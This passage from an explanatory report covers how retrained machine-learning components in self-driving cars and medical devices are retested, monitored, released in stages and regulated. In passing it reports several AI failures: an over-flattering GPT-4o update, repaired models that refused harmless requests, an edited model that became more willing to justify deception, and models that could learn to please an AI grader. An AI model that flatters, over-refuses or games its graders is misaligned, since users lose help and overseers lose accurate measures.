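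When the failure is harder to describe, engineers can add a monitor that estimates whether the model is likely to be wrong and makes the car slow down or request help. The rarer the failure, the more false alarms the monitor raises for each real one. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is dangerous for the detector, and the monitor flags 90% of those scenes but also 1% of the others. In a million scenes, it flags 900 dangerous ones and raises 9,990 false alarms, or about 11 for every real one. If the car brakes sharply each time, the monitor creates a new risk of rear-end collisions. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous scenes.

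The quickest response is usually to restrict the system's use, as Waymo did when it temporarily limited freeway driving. A restriction prevents the failure only if the system can detect when it applies. A car that must not drive in dense fog needs a way to measure fog and a safe way to stop if fog forms during a journey. Restrictions also reduce the service the system provides. A hospital that stops using a diagnostic program for one group of patients has to find doctors to read those patients' scans.

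None of these measures changes the model's weights, so they cause no negative flips in the model itself, but they can still make the whole system fail in cases it used to handle. The steering methods in PatchBench also left the weights unchanged, and some of the repaired models refused many harmless requests. A rule that makes a car stop for anything resembling a school bus would need to be tested with coaches and yellow lorries.

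If a failure is rare and its conditions are easy to recognise, a restriction or a rule may well have fewer drawbacks than retraining. Retraining is harder to avoid when a detector misses pedestrians in many kinds of scene, because a restriction broad enough to prevent the failures would keep the car off most roads.

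## How much retesting does each new version need?

Strictly speaking, a retrained component needs to repeat all its safety tests, because engineers cannot trace which of its answers the training has changed. This requires many tests when failures are rare. To show that a detector misses at most one stop sign in 1,000, a team has to test every version on about 3,000 signs. The team can avoid some of this work by reusing evidence from earlier versions, but usually only by assuming that retraining has left certain things unchanged.

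### Why the whole component

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that developers must revalidate the whole machine-learning system after any retraining. When programmers change a line of ordinary software, they use impact analysis to trace which functions use the line and which requirements depend on those functions, then repeat the tests for those requirements. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that this does not work for a neural network, because engineers can hardly interpret its structure and weights and so cannot find the root cause of a wrong answer or work out in detail what retraining has affected.

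They also considered whether methods for explaining a network's answers could restore the missing trace. They rated three such methods as partly able to help engineers check a model against its requirements, and none as fully able. Their assessment was brief and involved no experiment.

One of their design proposals avoids the problem by assigning the safety requirement to a separate monitor, which checks the network's output and, if it looks dangerous, stops the system or substitutes a safe value. If the monitor is independent enough, engineers can treat the network as not safety-related, and the evidence for the monitor remains valid when the network is retrained. This works well for steering commands, because simple software can reject one that is too abrupt. But the monitor would have to find a pedestrian itself to notice that a detector had missed one.

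### Three thousand signs without a miss

Suppose the car may miss at most 1 stop sign in 1,000. The probability that a detector exactly at that limit finds n signs in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A team that tests 2,995 signs without a miss can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit. In general, the number of tests needed without a miss is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. If the test plan allows one miss, the team needs about 4,740 signs, and if it allows two, about 6,300.

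The signs have to be independent of each other. At ten frames a second, 3,000 encounters produce about 174,000 images, but if those images showed only 50 different signs, they would be evidence about only those 50.

A detector that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. One that misses 1 sign in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of finding all 2,995. Even one that misses 1 in 10,000 fails about a quarter of the time. To be likely to pass, the team needs either a much better detector than required or a longer test that allows a few misses.

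These figures are for a limit on a single average. If the limit applies separately in ten kinds of weather and light, the team needs about 30,000 signs. To cover all 1,728 combinations of conditions in the stop-sign project, the team would need more than five million. If no earlier evidence counts, the team needs just as many for the next version.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

A cheaper test is to check whether the new version is worse than the old one. The team gives both versions the same cases and counts the positive flips (wrong to right) and negative flips (right to wrong). In the earlier example, where accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, 10,000 test cases would contain 500 positive and 300 negative flips. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. The usual measure of how far the result departs from that is

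z = (500 − 300) / √(500 + 300) ≈ 7.1

Chance alone almost never produces a z above 4, so the gain is clear. If the team had tested the versions on two separate sets of 10,000 cases, z would be only about 4.9, because one set might happen to be easier than the other.

Now suppose that 200 of the cases show pedestrians at night, with 2 positive and 6 negative flips among them. If each flip were equally likely to be positive or negative, the eight flips would have 256 equally likely outcomes. At most two flips are positive in 37 of these outcomes, and at most two are negative in another 37, so the probability of a result at least this lopsided is 74/256, or about 0.29.

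| Test cases | Positive flips | Negative flips | Change in accuracy, points | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 300 | +2 | below 0.001 |
| 200 pedestrians at night | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.29 |
| 600 pedestrians at night, same proportions | 6 | 18 | −2 | 0.02 |

The loss among the 200 pedestrians is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost five points to a gain of almost one. With so few cases, the team cannot distinguish a real loss from chance, even though this may be the group where a loss would do the most harm.

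A safety team can reverse the burden of proof by setting a maximum acceptable loss and requiring evidence that the real loss is smaller. This takes many more cases. If the maximum is one percentage point, the two versions are equally good, and they give different results on 4% of the pedestrians, the team needs about 2,500 pedestrians at night for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% significance level.

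A successful comparison does not show that the new version meets its safety requirement. A sign that both versions miss is not a flip, so the comparison does not count it.

### Using the same test again

A team that keeps retraining until a version passes will eventually pass by luck. Suppose 20 versions are all exactly at the unsafe limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and its test report would look just like a safe version's.

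To correct for this, the team can divide the 5% by the 20 planned attempts and give each version at the limit only a 0.25% chance of passing. Each version then has to get through about 6,000 signs without a miss. The team has to count every version it tests, including those it abandons.

All 20 versions can take this stricter test on the same 6,000 signs as long as the developers learn only that a version has failed, because that doesn't help them adapt the next version to those signs. Seeing which signs the detector missed would help them do so, which is why AMLAS keeps verification data from developers. A team that needs to examine the failures can move those signs to its development data, but it then has to collect a new test set.

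### Credit for earlier versions

If a team has years of good results, testing each new version from scratch seems wasteful. The team can use Bayesian statistics to turn those results into a starting probability, then update it as new results arrive.

Suppose a team has retrained a detector 20 times, and 2 of the new versions turned out to be damaged, each missing 1 sign in 200. The other 18 missed hardly any. The team gives the next version a 10% probability of being damaged, which is odds of 1 to 9. A damaged version finds each sign with probability 0.995, so after n signs without a miss the odds are

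(1/9) × 0.995ⁿ

The probability of damage drops to 1% after about 480 signs. A team with no such record might start at 50% and would need about 920. The numbers depend heavily on how subtle the damage is.

| Miss rate of a damaged version | Signs needed, starting at 10% | Signs needed, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 480 | 920 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,400 | 4,600 |

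The starting figure of 10% is uncertain. With 2 damaged versions in 20, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The team can also count only the damage it noticed.

The calculation also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones. A clean record from before August 2025 would have made Waymo less suspicious of the new prediction method, which then led its taxis to pass stopped school buses. A team can more easily justify relying on the record of earlier versions when it adds another batch of similar images than when it changes the method.

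### Changing only part of the safety case

Some of the evidence in a safety case does not depend on the model's weights. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) use this to build a safety case for a perception component, and most of the case stays the same when a new model replaces the old one. For each hazard, they multiply three quantities: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the component makes a dangerous series of errors in it, and how often those errors end in a crash.

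Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to notice an oncoming vehicle while waiting to turn left. With invented numbers, the car makes 1,000 such turns per million miles, overlooks the oncoming vehicle in 1 of 100,000, and crashes in half of those cases, which gives 0.005 crashes per million miles. After retraining, the team has to re-estimate only how often the car overlooks the oncoming vehicle. Salay and colleagues break that rate down by conditions such as rain, then into errors in single frames, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres. Only the claims about single frames depend directly on the model.

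This saves work if the other claims are unaffected. Salay and colleagues mention one exception. If the car avoids busy roads because its detector is known to do badly there, replacing the detector changes how often the dangerous situation arises.

Estimating the chance of a series of errors from the single-frame error rate is a less obvious weak point. Suppose three consecutive misses are enough to hide the oncoming vehicle, and both the old and new models miss it in 5% of frames. If the old model's misses are independent, the chance that it misses three given frames in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the new model's misses come in long runs, the chance is closer to 1 in 20. Frame-by-frame scores don't measure this difference, so a team using this method should retest the models on whole sequences as well as single frames.

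To allow for a limited number of test frames, Salay and colleagues add a margin to the measured error rate m:

z√(m(1 − m)/N)

N is the number of frames, and z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. This approximation is poor for rare errors. With 3 errors in 3,000 frames, it gives an upper limit of 0.25%, while an exact calculation gives about 0.37%. With no errors, it gives a margin of zero however many frames the team tested.

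Salay and colleagues demonstrate the template in a detailed case study. To check that the supposedly unaffected claims still hold after retraining, a team would have to retrain a component several times and retest those claims each time.

### Searching for evidence that no longer holds

A large safety case contains too much evidence for engineers to reread after every change. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) turn each piece of evidence into a formula or measurement and attach searchable tags to it.

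Their example is a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The safety case treats braking for a non-existent obstacle as harmless because it assumes that whatever is behind the vehicle stays at least its own full braking distance back. The tags for this claim include "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the traffic behind speeds up from 1.5 to 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its braking distance grows from 0.56 to 1 metre. A search of the tags finds the claim, and the software can calculate whether the usual gap is still long enough.

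If all the evidence remains valid, the engineers only update the stored values. If some of it is no longer valid, they try to make it valid again, for instance by collecting more data. A change in the component's task, such as labelling every pixel instead of drawing boxes, may force them to rewrite the safety argument.

The search is most useful for changes that engineers can name, such as a higher speed or a narrower corridor. Retraining changes the detector, so the search should return every test result that depends on it. The team is then following Morikawa and Matsubara's rule again, with a better list of what to repeat. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype but do not report how often it misses invalid evidence. They add that an argument may have gaps, so a team may want to repeat some tests even when the software finds nothing wrong.

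### Frameworks for managing updates

Wayve, a British self-driving company, uses a single neural network for all driving tasks. The method of Salay and colleagues would be difficult to apply to this system because it has no separate detector, so claims about it could not change on their own. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which has one author who works at Wayve, presents parts of a safety case for the system. For each change, the paper requires an impact assessment, regression tests, renewed verification and validation, and an updated safety case.

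A complete case built this way has at least 150 parts. The framework uses documented procedures, and audits of them, as evidence that changes are well managed. An audit can confirm that a company tests for regressions, but not that testing on 200 pedestrians at night is enough to find one. The paper acknowledges that its qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and leaves better ones to future work.

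Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, including one for changes to a system over time. That template has separate claims for the choice of changes, their implementation and deployment, and the infrastructure that supports them. The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and the safety case has to answer them. For a retrained detector, an important defeater would be that the new training data included some of the test images.

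Other frameworks rely on measurements from vehicles in service. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) attaches indicators to the claims in a safety case. In its example, an automated truck is not designed for heavy snow, and the indicator is how often the truck fails to recognise it. If the indicator exceeds its threshold, the team looks for the cause. The team may then correct the assumptions behind the threshold, or it may restrict the truck's use or change its sensors, and revise the safety argument to match.

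Correcting the threshold is reasonable if the original figure was a poor guess. But a team that raises it because a new version has exceeded it may be accepting a regression. Loba and colleagues illustrate the process with a minimal example, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works on a real update.

All these approaches depend on the team knowing when the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a team may not know this if its product is built on another company's language model. The supplier can update the model without notice, and the safety case then describes a version that is no longer in use. They offer a template for continuous updates and propose linking safety claims to live measurements. A hospital that depends on such a product could also insist on a fixed version or repeat its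 own tests regularly.

### Changes that nobody wrote a test for

A test set checks for failures that somebody has thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, search for differences between two versions of a language model without specifying beforehand what they might be. Both versions answer the same prompts, grouped by subject, and the method treats each group as follows:

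1. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ.
2. Another language model receives the hypothesis and answers to new prompts, without knowing which version wrote them. It scores how well each answer matches the description of one version or the other.
3. A statistical test keeps the hypothesis if these scores separate the two versions. The threshold is set so that no more than about 5% of the hypotheses kept should be false discoveries.

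Pope and colleagues checked the method by instructing a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the search four times for each persona, and every search identified it from prompts about other subjects. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona. This was a fairly easy test, because an explicit instruction is likely to cause a strong and consistent change.

The researchers also used the method to find side effects in real updates. In one, they edited ten facts in a small Llama model. Conventional yes-or-no questions showed almost no change in its personality, but in longer answers the edited model drifted into politics involving Albania and the Soviet Union and was more willing to justify harm or deception. Some of the edited facts concerned Albania, which may explain part of the drift.

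In another update, developers had tried to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The search found no differences using 135 groups of prompts about personality, but it confirmed about 10 of 50 hypotheses using prompts that mostly had the model complete statements about people and other named subjects. The updated model's answers were less complete and less accurate.

The search is cheap, at about nine cents per hypothesis, or $18 for 200. Its main weakness is that it examines only typical answers to a chosen set of prompts. Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures, which often matter most for a safety requirement.

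A team could adapt the idea to a detector by running both versions on unlabelled road recordings and collecting the scenes where they disagree. It could group these scenes by heatmap, as HUDD does with failures, and look for a pattern such as cyclists seen from behind. Some of the disagreement will come from randomness in training, which the team can measure by retraining the old version on its old data.

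### Running the new version silently

Developers can make the same comparison in vehicles or hospitals while the old version remains in control. The new version receives the same images, and the software records its answers without acting on them.

Silent running also lets the team reuse the old version's test results without assuming anything about how retraining works. Every sign the new version misses is either one the old version also missed or a negative flip. So if the old version misses at most 1 sign in 2,000, and at most 1 in 2,000 is a negative flip, the new version misses at most 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident in the total, the team can establish each limit with 97.5% confidence, which takes about 7,400 signs without a miss or flip.

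This way, the new version needs more encounters, but people have much less to label. Software can find the cases where the old version reported a sign and the new one did not, and people check only those. Some will be the old version's false alarms, which the new version has corrected. The calculation assumes that the silent run covers the same mix of roads and weather as the old version's tests.

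A silent run might have exposed the school bus problem. At the citation rate estimated earlier, a week of silent running across the whole fleet would have had about an 82% chance of including at least one case. To catch it, the company would have had to record what the new version planned to do, and somebody would have had to notice that it planned to drive on.

The team learns less from silent running about what happens after the versions disagree, because the recording shows the road from where the old version drove the car, even when the new version would have moved it elsewhere. To find out how other drivers would react to the new version, the team needs a simulation or a real drive.

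### Staged release and rollback

When a new version does take control, a company can start with a small part of the fleet and expand if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, and a new version runs on 1% of it for one week and on 10% for the next. The table shows what happens if the new version has a fault, assuming the company notices every failure.

| Failures caused by the fault | Expected in a week of full release | Expected during the two stages | Chance that the stages reveal it |
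|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 200 | 22 | almost 100% |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 20 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 1 per million miles | 2 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 1 per 10 million miles | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% |

Releasing a new version in stages greatly reduces the harm from common faults. But two weeks is too short to reveal rare ones, and a longer trial delays any improvements. The first cars also have to drive in the full range of conditions, because testing 1% of a fleet in sunny Phoenix doesn't show how the new version handles fog. Finally, the company has to measure the right thing. The small share of users who tested OpenAI's GPT-4o update seemed to like it, even though it was too flattering.

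Passengers and other road users bear the risk during a staged release, so it should come after the safety tests rather than replace them.

If a fault appears, the quickest remedy may be a rollback, which restores the previous version. The company has to keep that version ready and decide beforehand which results will trigger its return. A rollback also brings back the errors that the update fixed. For the update with 500 positive and 300 negative flips, it removes 300 errors per 10,000 cases and restores 500. It can still be the right choice if the 300 include errors involving pedestrians at night and the 500 are mostly harmless.

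The previous version already has safety evidence, but that evidence applies only if the rest of the system is unchanged. If the company has since allowed the cars onto faster roads, or removed a safeguard that the new detector seemed to make unnecessary, it has to reverse those changes too.

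## What do regulators require when a model is retrained?

Whether a developer needs new approval for a retrained model depends on the product and the country. In the US, a medical device maker can get permission for future versions before they exist, while a carmaker needs no federal permission for a new version but must remedy any safety defect it causes.

| Product | When a developer can release a retrained model without a new approval |
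|---|---|
| Medical device, US | A plan that the regulator has already authorised covers the change, and the new version passes the plan's tests |
| Medical device, China | Only the training data have changed, and performance does not differ significantly |
| High-risk AI system, EU | The developer planned the change in the first assessment, or the change affects neither compliance nor purpose |
| Aircraft, EU | The change is minor, and the company has the right to approve minor changes itself |
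| Car, under UN rules | The update does not affect a system that needed approval |
| Car, US | Always, as far as federal law is concerned |

### Plans that FDA authorises in advance

A change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits this plan with the device, and the FDA authorises the two together.

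FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan for AI should contain. FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. It is final, although FDA guidance is not binding. In May 2026, FDA's guidance on such plans for devices in general was still a draft. Its guidance on the whole life cycle of AI device software was also a draft, according to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026).

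A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might retrain the model on more data from the same kinds of patients, make it work with more types of scanner, or improve its results for one group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the model and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans in which software installs the changes automatically, and suggests limiting the range of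 such updates.

In the protocol, the manufacturer specifies what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift in the data, and how it will keep test data away from the developers. The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original and the most recent version. If each version only had to score within three points of the previous one, five updates could lower the score by 15 points without any version failing a test.

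In the impact assessment, the manufacturer considers how each change affects the others. This matters because changes that look beneficial when tested one at a time, as those in OpenAI's GPT-4o update did, can cause problems when combined. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before any of the new versions exist, so it can only predict these effects.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application. If it releases a significant change without one, FDA can take legal action, including seizing the product.

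### When a retrained alarm misses its criterion

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan in this example allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, but the model's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's.

FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the margin, the largest allowed drop in detection rate, is three percentage points, and the original version detects 900 of 1,000 test episodes. The retrained version gives far fewer false alarms but detects only 880 episodes, missing 40 that the original detected and detecting 20 that the original missed. The measured loss of two points is within the margin. But the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence only that the true loss is below about 3.3 points, so the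 retrained version fails because a loss larger than the margin has not been ruled out.

The manufacturer then has to record the failure and leave the change out. Hospitals keep the old version, so its false alarms continue. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. It can also ask FDA to accept a wider margin, but changing the plan generally requires a new application.

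If a manufacturer plans to use the same test data several times, FDA asks how it will prevent this from biasing the results. FDA does not limit the number of attempts, so the manufacturer still has to guard against a version that passes by luck.

In a variation on the example, retraining leaves the false alarms and sensitivity unchanged but lets the model predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

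Another hypothetical program recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. This also requires a new application.

### The second version of a lung program

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from other lung diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer made the second version under that plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, describe this version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

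The second version keeps the original network and adds another that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If a patient has no lung capacity measurement, the program uses only the original network. The manufacturer trained both networks on the same group of patients, so this update does not show what happens when a team adds training data.

The plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly rules out). Neither measure could be more than ten percentage points below the first version's. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

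| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it, correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The new version passed easily. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. The two versions gave different answers for ten patients. The totals imply that the new version corrected eight of the old version's errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the improvement is uncertain.

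A margin of ten points is wide for a program that finds 34 of 83 patients. If the new version did just under ten points worse, it would miss about eight more patients, almost a quarter of those the first version found. The manufacturer had already used these 300 patients to validate the first version. Reusing them makes the comparison fair, but a fresh group would have better shown how the new version performs on patients the company had never tested.

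### China and the European Union

In China, the same update would probably have needed a new application. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the country's medical regulator normally treats any algorithm change as major. A change to the training data alone requires a new application when the model's performance differs significantly from that of the registered version. The regulator does not allow models to keep learning while in use.

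Under the Chinese rule for new data, a clear improvement requires a new application, but a real loss may not if the test is too small to detect it. In the earlier example of 200 pedestrians at night, a loss of two points was not statistically significant, so a similar result for a medical device would count as a minor change.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to have the system assessed before selling it. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives two examples, extending a system to a different group of patients and letting it make decisions that it previously only supported. New training data can also require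 a new assessment if they affect compliance.

For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Unlike in China, the provider doesn't have to lock the model. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might submit anything from one sentence saying that it will retrain the model every quarter to a full protocol with acceptance tests. It is unclear what level of detail an assessor will accept.

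The rules also affect customers who retrain a product. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased program on its own patients' data could therefore take on the developer's legal duties.

Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. As Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), the EU adopted a regulation in July 2026 that postpones the high-risk duties to August 2028. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which of those duties to limit on the grounds that device law already gives equivalent protection.

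Until then, manufacturers must follow the existing device law, under which an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the device law, and negotiations were still under way in late August 2026.

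### Aircraft

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own approval systems. In aviation, engineers normally have to trace every piece of safety-related software to a requirement. They cannot do this for the weights of a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance.

For learning assurance, the developer supplies evidence about each step that produced the model. The evidence covers the requirements and operating conditions, the choice and labelling of data, the training, and tests of both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The steps resemble those of AMLAS. EASA also includes performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which data and model are in use). Retraining changes the data, the weights or both, so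 the developer has to update the evidence.

EASA is more restrictive about models that learn in service. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it describes its framework as "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". At first, it will also limit how critical an AI system's task can be.

EASA's rules for AI in aviation are still being developed. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA opened consultation on a first proposal, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link this work to the AI Act's requirements.

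A company could still retrain a model on the ground and install the new version. EU aviation law divides design changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones. A company with the right approval can accept minor changes itself but must submit major ones to EASA. A developer would struggle to argue that retraining a runway-detection model is a minor change, because engineers cannot trace which of the model's answers the retraining has changed.

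### Cars

Many countries, including EU members, approve each type of car before manufacturers can sell it, and apply UN Regulation No. 156 to software updates. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. Before each release, it must check whether the update affects any system that needed approval. If the update affects compliance, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. Otherwise it can release the update and keep a record of its reasoning. The car must also be able to restore the old software or reach a safe state if the installation fails.

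The manufacturer is the first to judge whether retraining matters. This is fairly easy if an update changes the car's maximum speed in automated mode, but harder if the update contains new weights for a pedestrian detector that has passed all its old tests.

The EU's additional rules for fully automated vehicles require the authority to examine the manufacturer's safety management as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer must also report safety-related events after the vehicle enters service. These reports give the authority some evidence about later versions, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

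In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve new software before release, although a state can impose its own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. If a release creates a safety defect, the manufacturer has to report it and provide a remedy, which is usually another software version, also released without NHTSA's prior approval. Waymo decided on its school bus recall about 15 weeks after releasing the version that caused the problem.

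Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should monitor AI components after deployment and revalidate them after retraining. The specification is voluntary, so it gives no regulator the power to stop a release. In March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for a separate part containing general requirements.

Companies do not seem to have built the specification firmly into their work. For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed industry professionals and researchers, conducting eighteen interviews in two rounds of twelve and six. They found that some practitioners knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it.

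### What a plan cannot fix

FDA's plans and the EU's exemption both depend on a developer being able to set limits on a change before making it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* objects that test results for one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) do not apply to the next version.

A developer can decide beforehand which data to use, how to train and which tests the result must pass, but many different models could still result. When Yan and colleagues replaced one network with another trained in the same way, the new network got some images wrong that the old one had got right, amounting to 6.44% of the test set. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so both networks could have passed the same acceptance test.

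Fibresolve's criteria also have this gap, because they count how many patients the program identifies, not which ones. Two versions could each find 34 of the 83 patients with, in principle, no overlap between them. A plan could close part of the gap by limiting the share of answers that change from right to wrong after retraining. If two of 300 patients' answers changed this way, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 2.1%. The plan could also set separate limits for important groups of patients, but this would require far more test cases.

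Even then, the limits would apply only to behaviour that somebody had thought to test. In the FDA's intensive-care example, retraining gives the model a useful ability that was not in the plan. Retraining could just as well introduce a harmful behaviour that the plan would have no test for.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests making claims about the training recipe instead of a single model. The developer would state an upper limit on the probability that a retrained model falls below a required score. In the simplest version, a developer trains 59 models independently with the same recipe. If all of them reach the score, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 models trained this way would fall short. This is feasible for a small detector but very expensive for a large model. The claim also covers only the data used in those runs, and the next batch of data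 may change the odds.

The acceptance test can also be unreliable, particularly if another AI model grades the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA guidance calls for a justified reference standard and separate test data but doesn't specify how accurate a language model must be to act as a grader. If developers use such a grader to choose an update, a model can learn to score higher with that grader without becoming more useful to patients. The paper therefore proposes that manufacturers also conduct an independent clinical evaluation. It acknowledges that much of the evidence for these problems comes from preprints.

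### Is approval in advance a good idea?

The main argument for approval in advance is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that without it, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. Suppose a program examines 10,000 scans a week and a known fault makes it miss one cancer in every 2,000 scans. If approving the correction takes six months, the program misses about 130 cancers in that time.

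Keeping the old model can also be unsafe, because patients, scanners and medical practice change. *AEGIS* counts more than 1,500 AI devices that FDA had authorised by June 2026, and says that marketed models are generally locked. It also says that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because manufacturers do not have to report one. A manufacturer with a plan can specify in advance how much decline will trigger retraining. It also has to set its acceptance criteria before it sees the results, which makes it harder to lower the standard for a disappointing version.

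The most important objection, from Freyer and colleagues, is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. Many rounds of retraining follow failures that nobody foresaw. A broader plan that promised to correct whatever goes wrong would be too vague to test. Plans limited to a few specific changes, which FDA prefers, are easier to check but less useful in an emergency.

Advance approval also means that nobody outside the company has to check a new version's results before patients depend on them. The manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the version has passed and keeps the records. If it later applies for another change, it has to summarise the earlier updates, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. A faster release also exposes patients to any new fault sooner. In the example of the missed cancers, if an update corrects one fault but introduces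 another of the same size, releasing it six months earlier has no benefit.

In a fresh review, the reviewers would see the finished version's results and could ask for tests that nobody had planned, though they would still miss some new faults because they would rely largely on the same kinds of tests. A fresh review matters most when the change is a new kind of network or input, as with Fibresolve. Approval in advance is easier to justify for retraining on more data of the same kind, provided that the plan sets limits for both new errors and average performance and includes enough test cases from the patients most at risk.
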